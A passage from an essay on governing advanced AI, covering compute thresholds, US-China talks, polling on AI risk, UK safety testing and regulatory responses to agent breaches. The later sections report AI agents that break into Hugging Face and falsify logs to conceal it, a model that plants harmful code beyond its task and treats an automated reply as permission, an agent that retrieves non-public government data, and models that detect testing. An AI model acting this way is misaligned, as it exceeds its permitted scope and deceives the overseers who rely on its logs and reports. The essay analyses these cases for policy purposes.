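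To keep covering the same capability, legislators would have to cut the threshold by two thirds every year at the slower rate, or by five sixths at the faster one. At the slower rate, a threshold of 10^25 would fall to 10^24 after 2.1 years, and 100 of the chips described above could reach that in about four months. The rule would then apply to many start-ups and university laboratories, most of them doing nothing dangerous. It would have Goertzel and Pitt's problem again, because it would not separate risky projects from ordinary ones.

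The leading developers keep using more computation, so they stay above a fixed threshold. The threshold catches whoever reaches a new capability first but misses many of those who reach it later. How much those misses matter depends on the danger. If the first superintelligence could take over the world, as Yudkowsky feared, the first project is the one to watch, and a fixed threshold is a good way to find it. If the danger is that a model could help someone design a pathogen, every later model with that ability matters too, and the threshold gives a government only a year or two to strengthen its defences.

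DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported training it on 2,048 chips. Epoch AI estimated that the training took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. V3 did better on most tests than OpenAI's GPT-4, which finished training in 2022 and used about 2 × 10^25 operations by outside estimates.

The same progress undermines a halt that relies on counting chips. Eight high-end chips, the most that Yudkowsky and Soares would let anyone keep without monitoring, would need about 40 years to perform 10^25 operations. But every improvement in training methods shortens the time those chips would need to train an equally capable model, so they would also outlaw publishing research on better methods. That ban would be far harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because an inspector would have to decide which papers it covered.

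### Models that anyone can download

DeepSeek also published V3's weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Someone who downloads a capable model does not need to train one, so the calculation above matters much less than how long downloadable models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI put this lag at about a year in late 2024 and, using a different measure, at about three months on average in October 2025. Both figures are shorter than the 2.1 years in the example, and the second is also shorter than the 1.3 years.

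The European Act's threshold still applies to large models that developers publish openly. But a regulator has to act before publication, because afterwards it won't know who has copies, and users can often remove a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the computation that its developer used.

A government may be unable to act in time if the developer is in another country. Several leading open models come from China, and American and European officials cannot inspect a Chinese company's data centre without Beijing's consent.

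### Why states defect

Cascio had doubted that any nation would risk falling behind its rivals. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that a limit on AGI research might even encourage other countries to work faster, since the first country to develop AGI could gain an immense military and economic advantage. They cited the economist James Miller, who feared that a nation losing the race might launch a nuclear attack to prevent its rival from finishing. Miller also thought that most nations would break a treaty because they could do so in secret. Companies face a milder version of this temptation, since each can reason that if it does not take a risk, somebody else will.

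Miller's argument depends on secrecy. If each side can see the other's largest data centres, it does not have to assume the worst, and a treaty limiting very large training runs becomes more like an arms control treaty that satellites can check. Smaller projects would still escape such a treaty. But rivals fear the largest projects most, so a treaty covering only those might be enough to slow the race. It would do much less to stop a dangerous capability from spreading later.

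After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. They did not agree on a name for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry did not adopt the American wording but said that it respected it. Diplomats can work around this difference, but a treaty that restricted "super intelligence" would need a definition that both sides accepted.

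The incident channel needs a definition too, though an easier one. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. This had already happened within the United States in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. People could recognise this as an incident without deciding whether the agents were AGI.

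Triolo said each government would first have to make its own major companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He also thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks. A government will probably find accidents much easier to report.

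An incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. Hughes wrote in 2007 that "we cannot allow a potentially apocalyptic event to spur us into action", and he wanted inspections in place before the threat emerged. The terms Washington and Beijing announced include no inspections or limits on training. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. He thought China was behind but near enough to believe it could catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

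In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the AI dialogue with China was under way and that the two countries were still setting up the channel. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If both governments used similar tests, they could compare models without relying on how much computation went into them. But they could test only models that had been disclosed, so each government would still have to rely on the other to find and report its own.

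## Can the public judge AGI risk?

Even when officials can find an AGI project, somebody must decide whether it may go ahead. Hughes and Hibbard wanted the people who decide to answer to voters, while Yudkowsky thought that voters gave a legislature only the illusion of being right. Their dispute mixes up three abilities, and people may have one without the others:

- They may be able to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. This depends on values, such as how much a cure for ageing is worth to someone who fears extinction.
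- They may be able to estimate how large the risk is, which takes technical knowledge.
- They may be able to choose whom to trust about the risk, as patients choose doctors without studying medicine.

In Hughes's story of the first atomic test, Teller estimated the risk that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and Compton set the limit of acceptable risk at three in a million. Compton's knowledge of physics did not make him better at choosing that limit than the people who would have died if that had happened.

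The positions in the AGI debate ask different things of the public:

| Position | Decide what risk is acceptable | Estimate the risk | Choose whom to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes's inspectorate | Yes, through elections | No, inspectors do this | Yes, by electing those who appoint inspectors |
| Hibbard's regulation | Yes, through a public movement | Only well enough to be alarmed | Yes, the experts who examine designs |
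| Cascio's open development | Yes, from the start | Only the volunteers who check the code | Less, because outsiders can check |
| Yudkowsky's early Friendly AI project | No | No | Only its donors and recruits |
| Yudkowsky's halt since 2023 | Yes, by refusing the gamble | No | Yes, the people giving the warning |
| Libertarian transhumanism | Each person decides alone | People learn by trial and error | Customers choose among companies |

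Yudkowsky objected early on that officials could not tell a safe design from an unsafe one. That objection is only about estimating the risk, and it does not show that voters are unfit to refuse it. The libertarian answer, letting individuals choose for themselves, works for deciding whether to use a chatbot, but nobody can opt out of an extinction risk that someone else has accepted.

### How much risk people will accept

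In polls, most Americans say they want strict limits on advanced AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12 per cent opposed strong regulation. The institute, a nonprofit, organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause in advanced AI training, so it has an interest in the result.

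Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults interviewed between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and rated reasons for and against developing it. Afterwards, 64 per cent said either that nobody should develop it or that development should wait until it is safe and controllable. Only 16 per cent favoured normal business development or faster. The description included the claim that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which probably made some people more cautious. But it also listed benefits, and two thirds of respondents thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to go ahead.

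Support for strict limits on AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. But when asked to choose between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 66 per cent chose the standards and 21 per cent the ban. When the alternative to the ban was no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban.

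These answers are less contradictory than they look, because a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans, and because people tend to agree with a statement when a pollster offers no alternative. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight wordings and was always well ahead of opposition. A politician could fairly conclude that most voters want binding rules, but not that most want a ban. Wording had a similar effect in April 2023, when a neutrally worded Rethink Priorities poll of 2,444 adults found 51 per cent in favour of a pause on some AI research. YouGov's versions of the question had produced 58 to 61 per cent.

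Competition with China makes some people more willing to speed up AI development. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* shows widespread concern about staying ahead. In an older poll by the conservative America's New Majority Project, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33 per cent, after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the leader. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), which asked voters directly about the trade-off, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

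Older voters are the most worried about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about it, against 41 per cent of those under 35. More argues against delaying AGI because people will die of ageing while they wait, but the people closest to dying of old age seem the least eager to hurry. This is only weak evidence, because the survey asked about AI in general and many older respondents may not have heard that AGI could help with ageing. Still, More was arguing on their behalf, so it would be reasonable to ask them whether they oppose delay.

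AI researchers want fewer restrictions than the public does on at least one related subject, AI that might have experiences of its own. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 66 per cent of the public agreed that governments should regulate such systems now, against 41 per cent of researchers. Researchers' greater knowledge may explain some of the gap, and so may their interests, since they would lose more from restrictions on their work. Researchers do not learn from their training how much danger other people should have to accept.

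People broadly support strong AI regulation but rank AI low among their concerns, as the review in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes. The paper also argues that talking directly about extinction is unlikely to build the movement that safety rules need. That is a problem for Hibbard, who expected frightened voters to force politicians to act.

### What people think after a briefing

People answering a survey may never have considered the question before. Deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, tries to find out what they would think if they had. Organisers recruit a representative sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, let them question experts and discuss the subject in small groups, and compare their opinions before and after.

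Fishkin's laboratory ran such a poll on AI in October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes control groups of 273 and 67 people, which help separate the effect of the discussions from changes that would have happened anyway.

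A month later the laboratory brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which plan and act for their users. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. In discussion they became open to these uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Meta, Microsoft and other companies were partners, though academics and nonprofits checked the briefing material for balance.

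The participants said under what conditions they would accept a risk, as oversight would require them to do. But they were discussing products they could imagine using, whose mistakes would mostly harm the user. AGI might harm people who never used it, and requiring a user's approval would not protect them.

A Swiss citizens' assembly also kept to nearer dangers. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the centre and its partners organised it in November 2025, drawing on a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Forty people deliberated for four days and wrote 20 proposals. The survey respondents worried most about malicious uses (81 per cent) and deepfakes (77 per cent). *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues, from a supporter's position, that believing in deliberation is not enough and that one has to ask which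 AI questions suit such assemblies.

The most direct evidence on extinction is much weaker. It comes from a public talk at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent.

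Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Newcomers' confidence also increased the most, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But their confidence would also have increased if they had simply believed the speaker, and a sceptic might have moved them as far in the other direction. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on human extinction, there was no control group, and the speaker helped to write the paper. Since an hour is enough to change a lay person's estimate, it would be unwise to base a licence on that estimate.

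### Forecasting AI progress

Researchers can check some technical forecasts against events. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey, held from 20 April to 11 May, in which all three groups forecast the "time horizon" of the best AI model.

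The research organisation METR devised this measure. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model several times on the same tasks. Longer tasks are usually harder for the model. An 80 per cent time horizon of three hours means the model succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a human expert three hours. The model may finish them much faster.

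| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year a model reaches 80% success on eight-hour tasks (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's median forecast for December was already too low in May, and the experts' was only about 20 minutes higher than the new figure.

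The public did much worse on the longer forecast. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes log₂(8/3.1), or about 1.4, doublings. According to the AI Policy Institute's report, the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Even at the seven-month rate, a model would reach eight hours after about ten months, in early 2027. The trend could slow, but the public expected the eight-hour mark a decade later than that, and the experts three years later. The general public would probably do even worse, because the public group consists largely of especially engaged participants in earlier research.

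Nobody can tell yet whether the end-of-2026 forecasts are right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may skip some models, and in early September it had no figure for Claude Opus 5, one of the summer's strongest models. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours on the easier standard of 50 per cent success.

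People can also be wrong about the present. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 36 per cent of American adults thought China was ahead of the United States in developing AI, and 12 per cent thought the reverse. Specialists such as Chris McGuire think China is behind. But "ahead" is vague, and some respondents may have been thinking of robots or factories. A third said they were not sure, a sensible answer from someone who has not followed the subject.

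The forecasts support Yudkowsky's doubt about lay estimates, but a time horizon measures only what a model can do. The danger also depends on what the model would try to do and who could stop it. The experts' advantage on software tasks may not carry over to those questions, and no one can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it.

### When experts disagree

Experts disagree widely about the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, the median estimate among 1,321 AI researchers was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. The forecasting institute's panel also disagrees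 about ordinary progress, with differences between experts accounting for about half of the variation in its forecasts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

Experts in building AI are not necessarily experts in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree* found that many skilled machine-learning researchers knew little about the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned. Ignorance may make them complacent, or people who already worry may be more likely to study safety. Forecasters can also misjudge specific capabilities. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was close on most tests but underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points.

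Disagreement on this scale undermines the claim that experts should decide alone. If a government would accept up to a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, it would proceed if it used the researchers' median estimate and stop if it used their mean. Whoever chooses the experts, or the method of combining their answers, in effect makes the decision, and technical knowledge does not settle how to choose.

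But if the public will accept no more than one chance in a thousand, risks of 5 and 16 per cent are both far too high, and the difference between them does not matter. The public would only need to decide whether to act on an estimate as low as LeCun's. A strict enough limit lets people make a reasonable decision without estimating the risk themselves, but it does not improve their own estimates, so they still depend on other people's.

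### Whom people trust

Most people would not leave decisions about advanced AI to technology companies. In Bryson Gillette's poll, adults most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop it, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and then technology companies. The order was similar in the Swiss survey: 57 per cent trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, 42 per cent the Swiss authorities and 10 per cent technology companies, according to the EPFL AI Center. A university ran that survey, which may have slightly raised the figure for universities.

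These are sensible preferences, because people who profit from a technology have a reason to play down its risks. In the American poll, 52 per cent of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, more than any other group the pollster listed. People can notice that kind of conflict of interest without technical knowledge.

The pollster Bryson Gillette sorted respondents by how many of 16 questions about current AI they answered correctly. The lowest-scoring 15 per cent most often wanted AI companies to decide, while high scorers preferred scientific organisations. High scorers were also more worried. Among them, 79 per cent thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, against 48 per cent of low scorers. The pollster concluded that knowledge makes people more cautious. But the quiz counted it as correct to say that AI can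 already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who already feared AI were more likely to score well.

Trust in a kind of institution also doesn't help people decide whom to believe when its members disagree. Trusting university professors, for example, doesn't settle whether to believe Yampolskiy or LeCun, who have both been professors. One adult in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, and officials would struggle to reassure them with any expert. Hughes's inspectors would therefore need to earn trust in ways lay people can check, for instance by publishing who pays them and how their past warnings turned out.

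### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition would give the public a formal part in the decision. The institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* gives as one reason for the ban that companies are pursuing the technology without broad public consent. By November the statement had more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama.

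Under the two conditions, scientists would judge whether superintelligence is safe and the public would decide whether it wants superintelligence, which is a sensible division of work. Either group could stop the project even if the other supported it.

Critics thought the call for a ban on superintelligence was impractical. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts an exchange between Dean Ball and Max Tegmark, the institute's president. Ball called the statement counterproductive because a worldwide prohibition would need a global body with essentially unchecked power. He also did not see how existing research could continue under the demand for safety first. Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce.

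Ball is right about enforcement, but campaigners can state a goal before they have a detailed law. Scher and colleagues have since tried to write one. They admit that their agreement would give up beneficial AI, end the United States' lead and create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course is riskier. Ball's worry about research is harder to answer. Scientists may need to experiment on very capable systems before they can agree that such systems are safe, and a strict prohibition could prevent the experiments needed to lift it.

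One of thezvi's readers objected, probably correctly, that no technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions before people adopted it. People came to accept cars by living with them and making them safer after accidents. They cannot learn to accept superintelligence that way if it could kill everyone, which leaves the public with very little basis for consent apart from trust in the scientists.

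The statement does not define "strong" support or specify whose support counts. Nearly all the polls are American, but superintelligence would affect everyone. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 30 per cent said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, so support could not exceed 70 per cent unless some of them changed their minds. A poll would be a poor way to settle the matter, since support for the same temporary ban was 21 or 63 per cent depending on the alternative offered. A referendum or legislative vote would at least fix the question beforehand and let both sides argue over its wording.

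## Can regulators judge and restrain AGI developers?

Once voters set a limit on the risk, officials must apply it to particular companies' models. Hughes thought that a determined government could do this, while Yudkowsky and the libertarians doubted it. There was so little to regulate that neither side had much evidence until 2026, when AI agents broke out of their developers' tests and into other organisations' computers.

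### What the British testers found

The best evidence that a government can judge advanced AI comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state research body whose staff test leading models, sometimes before release. It published its first general report in December 2025, after two years of testing. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the institute's parent department, reports that models succeeded at about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from under 9 per cent in 2023. It also reports that testers found a way round the safety rules of every system they tried, although finding a general method now took several hours instead of minutes. None of the models had behaved harmfully of its own accord, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

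Nine months later the institute had a less reassuring result from testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, in a simulation with some of the model's safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model went beyond the task and planted harmful code in simulated software that was out of bounds. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

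Yudkowsky had doubted that an inspector could tell whether programmers had taught a machine right from wrong. The institute counted how often the model exceeded its instructions instead of trying to judge its morals. A court could verify such a count, and a legislature could write it into a rule. Officials could also see that the newer model did worse than the older ones.

The institute's hardest test so far shows how quickly such knowledge goes out of date. Institute staff spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate weak point. They predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and a typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs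 that it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the reasons for caution, most of them from the institute itself. The models ran without their safeguards, no human defenders were on duty, and the network was smaller and tidier than a real company's. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, also quotes the testers' admission that a misconfiguration let the models start further inside the network than intended. The deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but still told British organisations to reassess their defences.

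As a regulator that publishes its own errors, the institute is doing better than Yudkowsky expected of officials. But its forecast was wrong, and it released its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI began selling the model, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards. The testers may have given OpenAI their results earlier, in which case the delay mattered less for safety. The institute has no power to block a release, so it could not have stopped the sale anyway.

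### Where testing gives out

Testing can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that one is safe. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance that it behaves well in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches roughly 3/n. After 100 clean runs, the true failure rate could therefore still be about 3 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs, in conditions like those in actual use. They can do better by designing situations likely to elicit misbehaviour, as AISI did, but only for kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of. The institute calls detecting new kinds of failure an urgent and unsolved problem.

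Testers can now give officials some of the evidence of danger they need to prohibit a model, but nobody can yet supply the evidence of safety they would need to license one. The lack of such evidence was Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard. The British results therefore fit his present demand for a halt better than his early belief that officials had nothing useful to contribute.

Tests also reach a ceiling, as METR found with its time horizons. Zero Energy has the same problem, since a model stronger than GPT-6.2 Astra could at most succeed every time. The institute said its results show the models' minimum abilities.

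Models can also recognise when they are being tested. AISI named this as the main limitation of its work on GPT-6 Astra, which may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. A model might behave better because it expects to be watched, or worse because it has worked out that nothing real is at stake. The second possibility would make the 29.2 per cent less alarming, except that agents have already attacked real organisations.

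Those attacks happened while OpenAI was still developing and testing its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers who see only the finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught them. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the attacks supports it. Hughes's proposed licences had the same weakness as testing only before release.

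### What Australia knew, and when

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline, based on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, from which the delays can be calculated.

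| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days |
| From that record until OpenAI emailed the agency that ran the portal | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It emailed an address that the agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public, and nobody there read the email for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff then did fairly well. They confirmed the flaw four days after reading the email and took the portal offline that evening. But they rated the incident "low" in impact and told their minister that it had no regulatory implications. The institute Australia had set up that year to understand AI heard about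 the incident only when someone in the minister's office asked whether anyone had told the institute.

The case supports Hughes, since a government that depends on a company's goodwill learns only what the company chooses to tell it, when it chooses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The case also raises a problem for Hughes, because his network of virus trackers and cyberwarfare agencies was supposed to notice such breaches, yet Australia's digital intelligence agency heard about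 this one from Services Australia, nearly three months after it happened.

Australia is now considering a duty to report such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one, but the duty would cover only the incidents a company finds. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records for its own incidents, using some 7,000 specialised chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A company under no pressure would be tempted to search less thoroughly, and few regulators could afford to repeat the search.

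Hughes also argued that open societies are better at catching dangerous projects. Australians know these dates because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents and a minister had to table them in parliament. Yet a security official at Services Australia had planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach unless both sides agreed. He may only have wanted time to check the agency's systems, which is normal practice after a break-in. Still, the government informed its citizens more slowly than Hughes's argument would suggest, and the disclosure helped to assign blame but came far too late to prevent anything.

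### The Hugging Face inquiry

In the Medicare case the company knew more than the government. But when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the attack began on 9 July during a test of hacking ability, and Hugging Face later reconstructed some 17,600 actions. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

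Yudkowsky conceded that a review board could do some good if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. OpenAI seems to have been such a project on the narrow matter of monitoring its own agents, since it admitted that it had not monitored them in ways its researchers considered important. An inspector could have asked who was reading the logs without having a theory of Friendliness.

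Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an outside inquiry into the breach by two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, who had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that he and his colleagues lacked good ways to understand what a large group of AI agents is doing. More time and staff would have helped with the volume of material, but Greenblatt's problem is a scientific one. A government inspectorate would face it too, and would also have to decide how far to trust its own AI.

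California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued OpenAI on 16 November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports his claim that the company had admitted to his office losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. If the figure is right, a state with legal powers learned something that outside researchers and voluntary disclosure had not revealed. The state also says that OpenAI obstructed its investigation, so it had difficulty using those powers.

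The figure also shows that a test before release might reveal little. OpenAI's review of past incidents covered billions of runs. Eighty losses of control in even one billion runs would be about one in 12 million, though the two figures may not cover the same runs. At that rate, testers who ran a model a few hundred times in ordinary conditions would almost certainly see no loss of control.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known types of weaknesses and too little supervision. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" for the world and says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI*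 (2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

Bonta is relying on old laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which is roughly what More and Bailey said would be enough. Libertarians can fairly point out that the case didn't need an AGI agency, and that OpenAI tightened its controls after a failure that physically hurt nobody, which is the trial-and-error learning they recommended. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and the threat of such a lawsuit had not made OpenAI watch its agents beforehand. Hughes's old reply about insurance also applies, since the method works only if the error is small enough that somebody can still sue.

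### Europe's questions

The European Union has come closest to the kind of regulator Hughes proposed, at least on paper. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

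So far the office has asked questions. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes, after Anthropic reported that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that Brussels lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she explained that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what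 their agents are doing.

Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step and said that formal investigations could follow. The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches happened before the office had its powers, so it could not have prevented them. By early December the office had still not announced a fine or a finding that either company had broken the law. Four months is too short a time to tell whether this reflects timidity or normal procedure.

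A more serious problem is that the AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers think it does not cover the escapes at all. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reads the law differently, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out and affects the European market, as at Hugging Face. Even on this reading, the office gains authority over a test only after the test has gone wrong.

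The research exemption is a decent example of the plausible but mistaken law that Yudkowsky predicted, though he expected the mistake to be harmful restrictions on an AI. European lawmakers instead assumed that the danger starts when a company sells the product, as with most consumer goods, and so left the riskiest period almost uncovered. They can amend the law, provided that nothing irreversible happens first, and Hughes would claim this as an advantage of democratic rules.

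### The White House Accord

The United States chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

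- Internal controls would watch models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats.
- An internal team would check that those controls work and fix any problems.
- An external auditor would check them independently.
- A committee of independent board members would review the audits and make sure the company acts on them.

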